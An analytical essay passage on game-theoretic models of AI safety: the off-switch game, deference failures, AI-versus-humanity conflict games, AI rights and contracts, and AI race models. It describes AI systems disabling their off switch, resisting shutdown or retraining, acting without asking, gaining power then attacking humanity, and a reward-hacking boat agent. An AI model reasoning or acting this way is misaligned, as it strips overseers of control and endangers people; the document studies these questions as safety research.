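Another reply is that Rob is right to overrule someone who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior (his belief before he hears from Alice) is sensible, but the same reasoning can lead Rob to do something terrible if his prior is strange.

In the earlier example, suppose the action is actually good 60% of the time, but the machine starts out 95% sure that it is good. The person errs 10% of the time. The machine calculates an average payoff of 9 for acting and 8.5 for waiting, so it acts. The true averages are 2 and 5, so its overconfidence lowers her average payoff by 3. Neth cites Carey (2018), among others, for the related point that deference can fail when the machine's model is mis-specified. In the extreme case, the machine's prior assigns the truth zero probability. No evidence can then correct the machine, and it treats every press of the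 switch as another human mistake.

The main attraction of the off-switch game is the prospect of a machine that defers to a person whatever its initial beliefs, which would help because people can't write down exactly what they want. The machine does defer in this way if it is sure that the person never errs. Once it allows for error, designers have to get its initial beliefs roughly right, and Neth suspects that this is as hard as writing down what people want.

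### A machine that has learned all it can

A machine may also become confident by watching the person and reading what she has written, until it has little doubt left. If it defers only because it is uncertain, its reason to defer disappears as it learns. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. In the running example, a machine that is 99% sure of +10 will wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

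The machine could stop deferring before it finishes learning. Suppose it could disable the switch, consult another source that is wrong 5% of the time, and then decide. Its expected payoff would be 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, compared with 5 for asking a person who errs 10% of the time. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's choice is the only source of information about U. They acknowledge that with other sources, a machine may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn, and decide for itself.

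Nobody can easily tell a machine that is sure of the person's aims and right about them from one that is equally sure but wrong. Defenders can ask what has gone wrong in the first case, since the machine does what she wants. But the switch is most useful in the second case, when the machine no longer has a reason to obey it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a better reply in a footnote. A machine that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack a fact that she knows, and so may choose something she knows would be disastrous. Uncertainty about facts could therefore give the machine a reason to defer to her even when it is certain of her aims. This reason to defer weakens as the machine comes to know more than she does, as people expect a superintelligence to.

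Designers could also rely on more than uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game in which the machine can block the shutdown command or cause it. A safe machine should do neither, and should still work well while it is on. According to the paper's title, safety also requires incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities. A chooser has incomplete preferences if there are some pairs of options that it neither ranks nor counts as equally good. Its utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of a lesser good can make up for losing any of a greater one. A machine that ranked obeying the switch as the greater good would not disable it for any expected gain, however confident it was, but it would also obey a toddler who pressed it.

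Neth argues that even if these failures are rare, one could be enough if the action is irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to fix the climate also turns the sky permanently orange. A confident machine that thinks people's answers could mislead it might carry out the plan without asking.

Russell sees the off-switch result as a step towards "provably beneficial" AI, but Neth thinks any such proof faces a dilemma. A useful guarantee needs strong assumptions, which may not hold for real machines, and weakening them to cover more machines leaves little that can be proved. He allows that someone may find assumptions between the two.

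He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems weigh options by the theory's rule, although nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to it. Tests of whether current models resist shutdown therefore measure what training has produced, and their results neither confirm nor refute the theorem.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game the person knows everything that matters. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and keep the others, including shared payoffs and a person who reasons perfectly. In their main example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations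 are equally likely. Running the code brings both of them these payoffs, and not running it brings 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The person doesn't know which code it has. If she has version 1.0, agreeing would give her an average payoff of −1, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, the average is 2, so she agrees. Across the four cases, the average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

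They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from the question that the code is modern. She agrees if the version is 2.0 and refuses if it is 1.0, which avoids the crash. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, and no other plan does as well. So a machine that shares the person's aims completely should sometimes act without asking her, even though she never makes a mistake.

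If either the person or the assistant knows everything relevant that the other knows, the better-informed side can make all the decisions. An assistant that is better informed in this way never needs to defer to the person. This is a problem for using deference to control a superintelligence, because the machine would usually be the better-informed side.

Giving the person more information can lead the assistant to consult her less often. Garber and colleagues show this by adding a version 1.1 to a variant of the example. When the person sees only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the whole number, the best plan is for it to run one type of code without asking, which raises the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always asked. The assistant does better by asking only in the cases where she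 can best use her extra knowledge.

Communication also has mixed effects. If the assistant could report which code it has, always asking would bring (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2, and it could defer every time. In general, full communication by the machine restores deference, but partial communication may not. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one extra message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. Full communication also requires a person who can understand everything the machine reports, which may be the hardest condition to meet with a superintelligence.

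In the model, none of this harms the person, because the assistant bypasses her only when that raises her average payoff, and she would agree to the plan in advance. The danger comes from a case outside the model, where a machine with the wrong aims could also bypass her. She would find this harder to notice if she had already approved a policy of sometimes not asking.

### Ismail's theorem

So far the machine has been trying to help. Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, considers games of every kind between a person and a machine, including games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) summarises his result. He makes four assumptions, and at most three of them can be true together:

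- The person is rational and knows how to choose the best action.
- The person is strategically unpredictable, so the machine can't foresee their choices.
- The person has access to the machine's strategy.
- The machine is superhuman, both in games with a clear winner and in games without one.

The conflict arises in a simple game in which a person and a machine each show heads or tails. The machine wins 1 point from the person if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the machine favours heads even slightly, a person who knows this and reasons correctly shows tails and comes out ahead on average. The machine can prevent this only by choosing heads or tails with equal probability, and then it breaks even on average. Either way it fails to outperform the person, though it would win every round if it could predict the person's choice.

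The theorem offers limited reassurance. A machine that fails to beat a person at even one game is not superhuman in Ismail's sense. But a superintelligence in the usual sense only needs to exceed people at nearly all tasks, so it could lose or draw at coin-matching and still be far beyond human control. The theorem also doesn't address whether the machine's aims are good.

It is more useful as a list of advantages that people could try to keep. They could limit the data from which machines learn to predict them, or insist that researchers can inspect the machines. But inspection helps only if researchers understand what they find. King's College London describes the person's weakness as lacking access to the machine's strategies or failing to understand them, and a file of a neural network's billions of parameters provides only access. Someone deciding whether to press the off switch has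 the same problem, because she needs some idea of what the machine will do next.

### Two people and one switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the person in their game could, at the extreme, represent the whole human race. That treats humanity as a single player who has one U and controls the switch. They leave adding a second person to future work, but a small extension of Neth's hotel example shows what can happen when there are two.

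Suppose Rob is booking for Alice and her colleague Carol. For each of them independently, the hotel is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Each knows what it is worth to her and answers accordingly. Rob tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, which is one of many disputed ways to combine people's values.

If Alice were travelling alone, booking without asking would bring an average of 4 and asking would bring 6, so Rob would ask. With two travellers, booking without asking brings an average of 8. If Rob asks and either traveller can veto the booking, it goes ahead only when both like the hotel. That happens 36% of the time and brings 20, for an average of 7.2. Rob should therefore book without asking, even though neither traveller ever misjudges her own interests. If a hotel is worth −5 to Carol and 10 to Alice, Carol is right to veto it for her own sake, but Rob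 counts the veto as a mistake because it lowers the pair's total.

Rob again has a reason to defer if both people must object to stop the booking, because asking then brings 9.6. But if a bad hotel loses 20 instead of 5, letting either person veto the booking still brings 7.2, while requiring both to object brings only 2.4. So whether Rob has a reason to defer depends on who may use the switch, and the best rule depends on the payoffs that Rob is uncertain about.

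Rob may also prefer to choose whom to ask. With the original payoffs, he gets 8.4 by consulting Alice alone and following her answer, which is more than he gets by booking outright or by giving both women a veto. Carol then has no say, although Rob gives her interests the same weight as Alice's.

The travellers can respond too. If Carol has a veto and would prefer another hotel, she may refuse one she would otherwise accept, to make Rob look again. Her refusal then no longer shows that the hotel is worse for her than no booking, which gives Rob one more reason to discount the refusal.

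## Humanity against a misaligned AI: the conflict game

Rob might overrule the two travellers, but he does it to get them a better trip. A machine with aims of its own has a more direct reason to resist being switched off, and the people who control the switch have a reason to use it before the machine can act. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this confrontation as a game between humanity and an AGI. They knew of no earlier published formal model of such a conflict. They assume that attempts to align the AI have at least partly failed, and ask whether a change in the law could still make peace worth more to both sides than war.

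### Which AI systems the model covers

The AI in the model has three features. First, its goals conflict with people's goals. For this to be true, it only has to steer the world towards outcomes people don't want, using resources they would rather use for something else. It doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone.

Salib and Goldstein think this is likely because developers give AI systems goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour during training, and the same rewards can fit several goals. One system trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Even a partial mismatch can produce a conflict. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the first AI has a reason to resist.

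The second feature is strategic reasoning, the ability to predict what others will do and plan around it. An AI without this ability would take no precautions against people who meant to shut it down.

The third is moderate power. People can reliably control a low-power AI however much its goals differ from theirs. A high-power AI could defeat humanity so easily that it would have nothing to fear or gain from people. A moderate-power AI might win or lose a war with humanity. Salib and Goldstein think this range is very wide and could include some systems that far exceed human abilities.

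### Why both sides attack

Under current law an AI system is property. Its owner may copy, retrain or delete it, and the police and courts will back the owner against anyone who interferes. The AI has no legal protection, so Salib and Goldstein call its position a state of nature, the term Hobbes and others used for life without government.

Each side can attack or ignore the other. A human attack is anything that stops the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown and retraining. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing theirs. Each side would make its attack permanent, because an opponent who recovered could strike back. Humanity's payoff comes first:

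| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humanity ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the AI attacks, humanity gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring it. If the AI ignores humanity, humanity gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is therefore humanity's dominant strategy, and the AI's too, because its payoffs are the same. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored each other. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two neighbours and their meadow, but with much higher stakes.

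The payoffs rest on four assumptions. A successful attacker gains the resources its victim would have used. Attacks destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over. Attacking is better than being attacked. A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

Salib and Goldstein note that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. If a lone attack destroyed so much that the attacker ended up with 2,900, the result would be an assurance game. If a war between two attackers left each with −500, the result would be a game of chicken. Each side would rather give way than fight, and in the stable outcomes one side would attack while the other submitted.

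They acknowledge both alternatives but choose the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many conflicts and is the hardest of the three to escape. The second is a good reason to test a remedy on that game, but it doesn't support their other claim, that war will happen by default.

The result also depends on which kind of equilibrium the modeller looks for. War is the game's only Nash equilibrium, but mutual restraint is its only Berge equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could raise the other's payoff by changing its own move. Humanity gets 3,000 when the two sides ignore each other, and the AI could only lower that payoff by attacking. The same is true with the roles reversed.

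But the players will reach that outcome only if each chooses for the other's benefit and trusts the other to do the same. Two good neighbours might manage this, but a misaligned AI that cares only about its own goals has no motive to, and if it had one, much of the alignment problem would already be solved.

### Why a right not to be harmed does little

Salib and Goldstein argue that a law punishing AI systems for attacking people would not deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it, because no punishment could leave it worse off.

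A right could work where a threat doesn't, by giving the AI something to lose. Suppose the law forbids owners to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent. They can still make it work for them all the time. Humanity now chooses between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying:

| | AI attacks | AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity exploits | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
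| Humanity ignores | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Humanity does better by exploiting the AI, whether the AI obeys or attacks. The AI can foresee this and would get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. The right therefore prevents a war and leaves both sides better off than in the original equilibrium.

But this works only if there is enough value to share. The AI obeys only if it gets more than 1,000 by doing so. Humanity keeps exploiting the AI only if that brings more than the 3,000 it would get by ignoring it. The two payoffs must add up to more than 4,000. Here they add up to 5,000, the value of a one-sided attack in the original table, because the right only transfers value from humanity to the AI. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no split would satisfy both conditions.

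Perversely, if people came to feel sorry for the AI during this peace and stopped exploiting it, the AI's best response would be to attack them, which would bring it a payoff of 5,000 instead of 3,000.

More generally, the AI has little reason to believe that the right will last. People lose whatever the AI gains from the right, so they will be tempted to take it away. If the AI expects them to do so eventually, it expects the original game to return and has a reason to attack first. Humanity is similarly tempted to attack first if it expects the AI to grow stronger, since it would rather fight now than later. Political scientists call this the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

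### What contracts change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs different rights, ones that companies already have. An AI could make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damaged it or its property.

They begin with an ordinary sale. A seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3. If both keep the bargain, each ends with 3. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money and doesn't deliver does equally well. So neither keeps the bargain, and each gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay compensation and the parties bear some legal costs, cheating leaves each of them with 2, so keeping the bargain becomes the dominant strategy.

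An AI could trade in the same way, perhaps by designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Today nobody has to keep a promise made to an AI, and its owner may take whatever it earns.

The two sides couldn't simply sign a contract not to attack each other. If the AI broke it by overthrowing humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains, and small bargains add up. In the combined game, the players can trade or attack in every round. Trade brings each of them 3 and leads to another round, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought each side 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack:

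| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humanity trades | 0, 5000 | more than 5000 each |

This also gives the AI a better reason to trust people, because they profit from honouring its contracts. If it had only a right not to be harmed, people would give something up to respect that right and gain nothing in return.

The other two rights support the contracts. Without property rights, an AI couldn't keep what it earned, and if people were free to damage it, their offers would amount to threats. Salib and Goldstein doubt that it would also need political rights, since foreign companies trade without a vote. They oppose giving AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because each right could let them gain power quickly or unseen.

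They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on states found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. This evidence makes the mechanism plausible, but neither side in these cases could replace the other's labour by copying itself. The Israeli trial also measured votes, which are weak evidence of whether a side would give up a war it expects to win.

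### How much trade peace requires

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that contracts turn the conflict into an assurance game, in which war is still an equilibrium. The trust each side needs in order to choose peace depends on how much trade is worth.

Let V be the total value of trade to each side, and let *q* be the chance, as humanity sees it, that the AI attacks. Trading brings humanity (1 − *q*)V on average, and attacking brings 1000*q* + 5000(1 − *q*). Trading is better if

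*q* < (V − 5000) / (V − 4000).

The AI faces the same threshold. It rises steeply with the number of rounds the two sides expect to play:

| Rounds of trade | Value to each side | Trade only if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 96% |

In a game of 1,667 rounds, the shortest in which trade is better than attack, a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the other side will attack is enough to start a war. If the players expect a much longer game, peace can survive a lot of distrust.

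This matters for the claim that rational players would choose peace on their own. Salib and Goldstein appeal to two standard tests for choosing between equilibria. Payoff dominance favours the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which here is peace. Risk dominance, in a symmetric game like this one, favours the option that does better when a player thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. Peace is risk-dominant only when trade is worth more than 6,000.

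Their appendix gives a shorter version with smaller numbers. A lone attack is worth 10 to the attacker and 0 to the other player, a mutual attack is worth 2 to each, and three rounds of trade are worth 12 to each. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade expects (2 + 10) ÷ 2 = 6 from attacking and (0 + 12) ÷ 2 = 6 from trading. The appendix calls cooperation the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but on these figures it ties with mutual attack.

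The model also gives gains in the distant future the same weight as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting later gains would generally just mean that peace needed more rounds. This holds only if the discount is tiny. If each round counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 300 in total, far less than 5,000. Trade can outweigh attack only if the discount is below 0.06% a round. With one round a day, that allows a discount of about 20% a year, but with one round a month it allows less than 1%. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so the rounds might be very frequent, but nobody knows how much each contract would be worth compared with a conquest.

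The model also assumes that an attacker gets 5,000 in total whether it attacks in the first round or the thousandth, so a late attacker loses everything it has earned from trade. In the appendix, each side has earned 8 after two rounds. A third round of trade would bring each side's total to 12, while attacking would leave the attacker with 10.

If the attacker could keep its 8 and add the 10, it would have 18 and would attack. Backward induction would then move the attack to the first round. The incentive to attack might be even greater in reality, because trade would have enriched the loser too, whereas the value of what can be seized never rises in the model.

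A game with no fixed end avoids this unravelling, provided that future trade is always worth more than an attack. Salib and Goldstein say that their result needs such a game. But if both sides could foresee a date after which the AI would no longer need people, they could reason backwards from that date, and contracts would then be subject to the Thucydides Trap as well.

### When each side depends on the other

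Contracts make peace more valuable. Peace also becomes more attractive if winning a war is worth less, as it would be for an AI that still needed people to run its power plants. A 2025 extension of the model covers the second case in a single round, without contracts or future trade.

In the first case the dependence is moderate. The AI helps to manage supply chains and electricity grids, while people control the power plants and data centres:

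| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 500, 500 | 3000, 0 |
| Humanity ignores | 0, 4000 | 3500, 3500 |

Humanity no longer has a dominant strategy. If the AI is peaceful, humanity's payoff is 3,500 if it leaves the AI alone and 3,000 if it destroys the AI and loses its services. But the AI still does better by attacking, whether humanity is peaceful (4,000 against 3,500) or attacks (500 against 0). Humanity can work this out, so it attacks too, and war remains the only equilibrium even though only the AI prefers conquest to peace.

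In the second case the AI also relies on people to repair and expand its data centres, and people have come to rely on it for much of their wealth:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 500, 500 | 2000, 0 |
| Humanity ignores | 0, 3000 | 4000, 4000 |

This is now an assurance game. If humanity thinks the AI will attack with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 500*q* + 2000(1 − *q*) from attacking and 4000(1 − *q*) from ignoring the AI, so ignoring is better if *q* is below 0.8. If the AI thinks humanity will attack with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 500*p* + 3000(1 − *p*) from attacking and 4000(1 − *p*) from ignoring humanity, so it should ignore humanity if *p* is below two-thirds. The AI needs more reassurance because it has more to gain from a successful attack.

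These thresholds depend on assumed payoffs that nobody has measured. If a lone attack brought the AI 4,100 instead of 3,000 in the second table, war would again be the only equilibrium. In the first table, lowering the same payoff from 4,000 to 3,400 would make peace possible. A more robust lesson is that peace becomes an equilibrium once neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. But to apply that lesson, an adviser would need to know whether a real AI would gain by attacking, which can't be learned from the model.

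Dependence may also fade, as in the same extension's example of an AI and the company that built it. At first the AI relies on the company's computers and staff, so attacking alone would bring it 1,500, while peace brings each side 4,000. Once the AI has found other support, attacking alone would bring it 5,000. Attacking is then the AI's dominant strategy, and the company, expecting this, attacks too, which leaves each side with 800.

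The company could have avoided this by shutting down the AI in the early stage, for a payoff of 2,000. If it foresees the later war, it does better by waiting only if the peaceful years bring it more than 1,200. An early period of dependence therefore gives people time to build trust, but also a reason to shut down the AI before that period ends.

### Who decides for humanity

Replacing humanity with one company changes the game because humanity was never a single player. Salib and Goldstein treat it as one to keep the model simple, as classic models of war do with states. They argue that millions of copies of one AI system might act as a single player if they shared the same goals and could coordinate, but they have no such argument for people.

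Their own account of why a company would shut down its AI shows how far human interests diverge. The company gets the benefit of replacing a misaligned system, while the danger of retaliation falls on everyone. Suppose that keeping an AI as property brings a company 100 but creates a 10% chance of a conflict in which humanity loses 2,000. If the company would bear 1% of that loss, its expected loss is 2 and everyone else's is 198. The company would keep the AI as property, but a unitary humanity would not, because people as a whole lose 100 on average.

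Salib and Goldstein answer that the law can make people follow a common policy. Officials mostly enforce the rules they are given, so a legislature that granted AI systems contract rights would change what companies, judges and police did. Salib and Goldstein don't expect companies to give obsolete systems bank accounts voluntarily.

They also consider that law may have no such power and that each side may follow its deeper interests regardless. They argue that granting the rights would still signal that people intended to trade, and that such a signal is useful in an assurance game.

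This is a reasonable answer, but it depends mostly on a legislature that doesn't appear in the table. The companies that would lose their property could lobby against the change. One country's law also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, which matters when states and companies are competing.

A two-player game also leaves out the possibility that some people side with the AI. Once an AI can own money, it can hire people, and some of them might help it against the rest of humanity. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or political influence. That would address the danger directly, but the need for such a rule shows that humanity might not act as a single player.

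### An AI far stronger than people

The case for contracts depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to sell even if AI systems became better than them at every task.

Their argument rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that it can pay to hire someone less skilled than oneself. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour would lose $500 in fees by spending half an hour on her tax return. An accountant would take an hour but charge $300, so hiring one saves the lawyer $200.

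Suppose an AI wants to find as many prime numbers as it can but is short of computer chips. Any chip time it spends steering repair robots is lost to the search. It might therefore pay people to maintain its servers, and the better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would gain by doing so.

The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that if energy is scarce, the AI would rather take the world's power supply and let people die. They hope that a very capable AI would remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors.

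Comparative advantage also explains only why trading is better than not trading, not why it would be better than taking what the other side has. Suppose a technician saves the AI chip time worth 500 a day, while the land and electricity that keep her alive would be worth 50 a day to it. The AI gains by keeping her alive. But it would gain 50 a day by taking the same resources from someone whose work it didn't need, unless the law stopped it or it would lose too much by fighting. Trade might therefore protect only useful workers, a possibility that a model can't represent if it treats humanity as one player with one payoff.

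War destroys resources, which gives both sides a second reason for peace, but this reason weakens as the AI gets stronger. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more than 40%. If instead the AI would win 99% of the time and a war would destroy only 1% of resources, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting and humanity about 1%. A peaceful bargain would still be possible, but the AI would accept it only if people kept less than 2% of the world's resources.

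By the same arithmetic, humanity should surrender without a fight if the AI would reliably leave it more than 1%. But people who had surrendered could not rely on the AI to keep such a promise, just as an AI could not rely on people to respect its rights when doing so meant giving something up. They would also have even less power than the AI to punish a broken promise.

Salib and Goldstein don't claim that their proposal works for AI systems stronger than this. They write that "We are dead either way" if the first serious candidates for rights are already high-power systems, so granting or refusing rights makes no difference.

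The harder case is a moderate-power AI that uses its rights to become a high-power one. It trades peacefully for years, spends its earnings on more computing power, and attacks once it can no longer lose. The rights would then have delayed a war that people might have won until they could no longer win it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger but think that rights would still reduce risk on balance, because without them a moderate-power AI would attack anyway. That reply assumes that the game without rights is a prisoner's dilemma. If it was an assurance game instead, war was not certain, and the rights may have helped the AI become a more dangerous opponent.

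They propose to limit the danger by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to improve its own abilities without human oversight and require it to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would have some effect once an AI has property and customers to lose. A penalty should depend on how far the violation helped the AI escape control, since the violation may not have caused any harm yet. Penalties work only while people can still impose them, so the duties have to keep an AI from becoming too strong to punish.

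People could also make an attack less rewarding. An off switch that only sometimes worked would still make an attack riskier for the AI. So would a system that destroyed the world's advanced chip factories if people were about to lose. Destroying the factories would hurt the AI more than it would hurt people. In the contract game, lowering the value of a successful attack from 5,000 to 4,000 means that the total gains from trade exceed it after 1,334 rounds instead of 1,667. But the model leaves out the possibility that a device of this kind could go off by mistake.

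Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late. People could simply dominate a weak AI, so paying it for its work would be a costly signal that they meant to cooperate with stronger ones. The best objection they can think of is that rights might be hard to take back. They reply that if an AI tried to overthrow humanity and failed, people would quickly agree to override its rights, and that this would be less morally difficult than overriding a person's. But an AI deciding whether to trade or attack would have to consider how readily people would override its rights. It could keep every contract and still lose them because of something another AI had done.

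## Rival developers and states: the race game and the slowdown of 2026

A country's AI regulations can't bind developers abroad, and a company that takes precautions alone may lose to one that takes none. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race to build the first powerful AI. It appeared as a journal article in 2016, and later modellers of AI races treat it as a foundation.

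### Trading safety for speed

Each team in the model has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI instead, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

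The value of μ determines how much capability matters. If μ is 1, a team can close even the largest possible capability gap by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 5, most gaps are too wide to close this way.

In the simplest case no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Suppose all *n* teams choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the cut brings the team ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

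*s* = μ / (*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, safety is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Extra rivals make each team less likely to win, so a team has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous, while what it gains by cutting corners stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability, it sets *s* to that capability divided by *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones.

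If everyone knows everything, the result depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, so overtaking isn't worthwhile if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets *s* to Δ/*e*, which means that a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions.

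With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every column, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds throughout the model. They also find, to their surprise, that ignorance is always safest. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

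Learning about rivals' capabilities has a less consistent effect. At an enmity of 0.5, publishing everyone's capability makes five teams slightly safer than if each knew only its own. But if μ is 5, publication raises their risk from about 1% to 22%. When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too. Publication leads even a strong leader to take risks if another team is close behind.

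Adding teams can also either raise or lower the risk. With private capabilities, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With public capabilities, the same increase raises the risk from 10% to 22%. Advice to reduce the number of competitors is therefore less robust than advice to reduce hostility between them.

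The race itself depends on the assumption that safety reduces speed one for one. If careful teams instead attract better researchers, they might recover half of the lost speed. Cutting corners would then gain a team only half as much speed, and when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety would double. With μ = 1, the risk would fall from 50% to zero for two bitter rivals and from 80% to 60% for five.

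### Countries that choose whether to hurry

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team races. In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that this leaves out why players invest in speed. In their game, two countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first, and the other benefits only from adopting it later.

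The result depends on how much danger acceleration adds. For illustration, suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If both countries choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance. If the winner accelerated, each country loses C because the winner's AGI is riskier.

If both choose the baseline, each gets 6. A country that accelerates alone gets 8.4 − 0.8C, and the other gets 3.6 − 0.8C. If both accelerate, each gets 6 − C. The value of C determines which game they are in:

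| Cost of hurried AGI to each country | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | Prisoner's dilemma: each accelerates whatever the other does |
| Between 3 and 12 | Assurance game: each accelerates only if it expects the other to |
| Above 12 | Neither accelerates, whatever the other does |

This agrees with Abraham and colleagues' main result. Countries accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

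The model also assumes that both countries perceive the same risk. If the United States thought C was 5 and China thought it was 2, China would accelerate whatever the United States did. If the United States knew this, it would accelerate too, although it would have kept to the baseline if China had also thought C was 5.

### Root's path from sabotage to cooperation

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, models the United States and China through a series of games. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. The payoffs below are illustrative numbers with that structure, not Root's own. The payoff of the United States comes first:

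| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| United States sabotages | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that a breakthrough in AGI might bring. Suppose a country that escapes sabotage has a 10% chance of developing one, which would add 10 to its own payoff and take 20 from its rival's. If both countries cooperate, each now gets 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. If only one sabotages, it gets 6 and its victim gets −2. If both sabotage, each still gets 1. Sabotage now gives a country 3 more than cooperation, whatever the other country does.

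Repeating the game can make cooperation possible, as it did for Hobbes's promise-keepers. Under the payoffs in the first table, two countries that answer any sabotage with permanent sabotage can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 25%. Adding the weapons raises that minimum to 60%.

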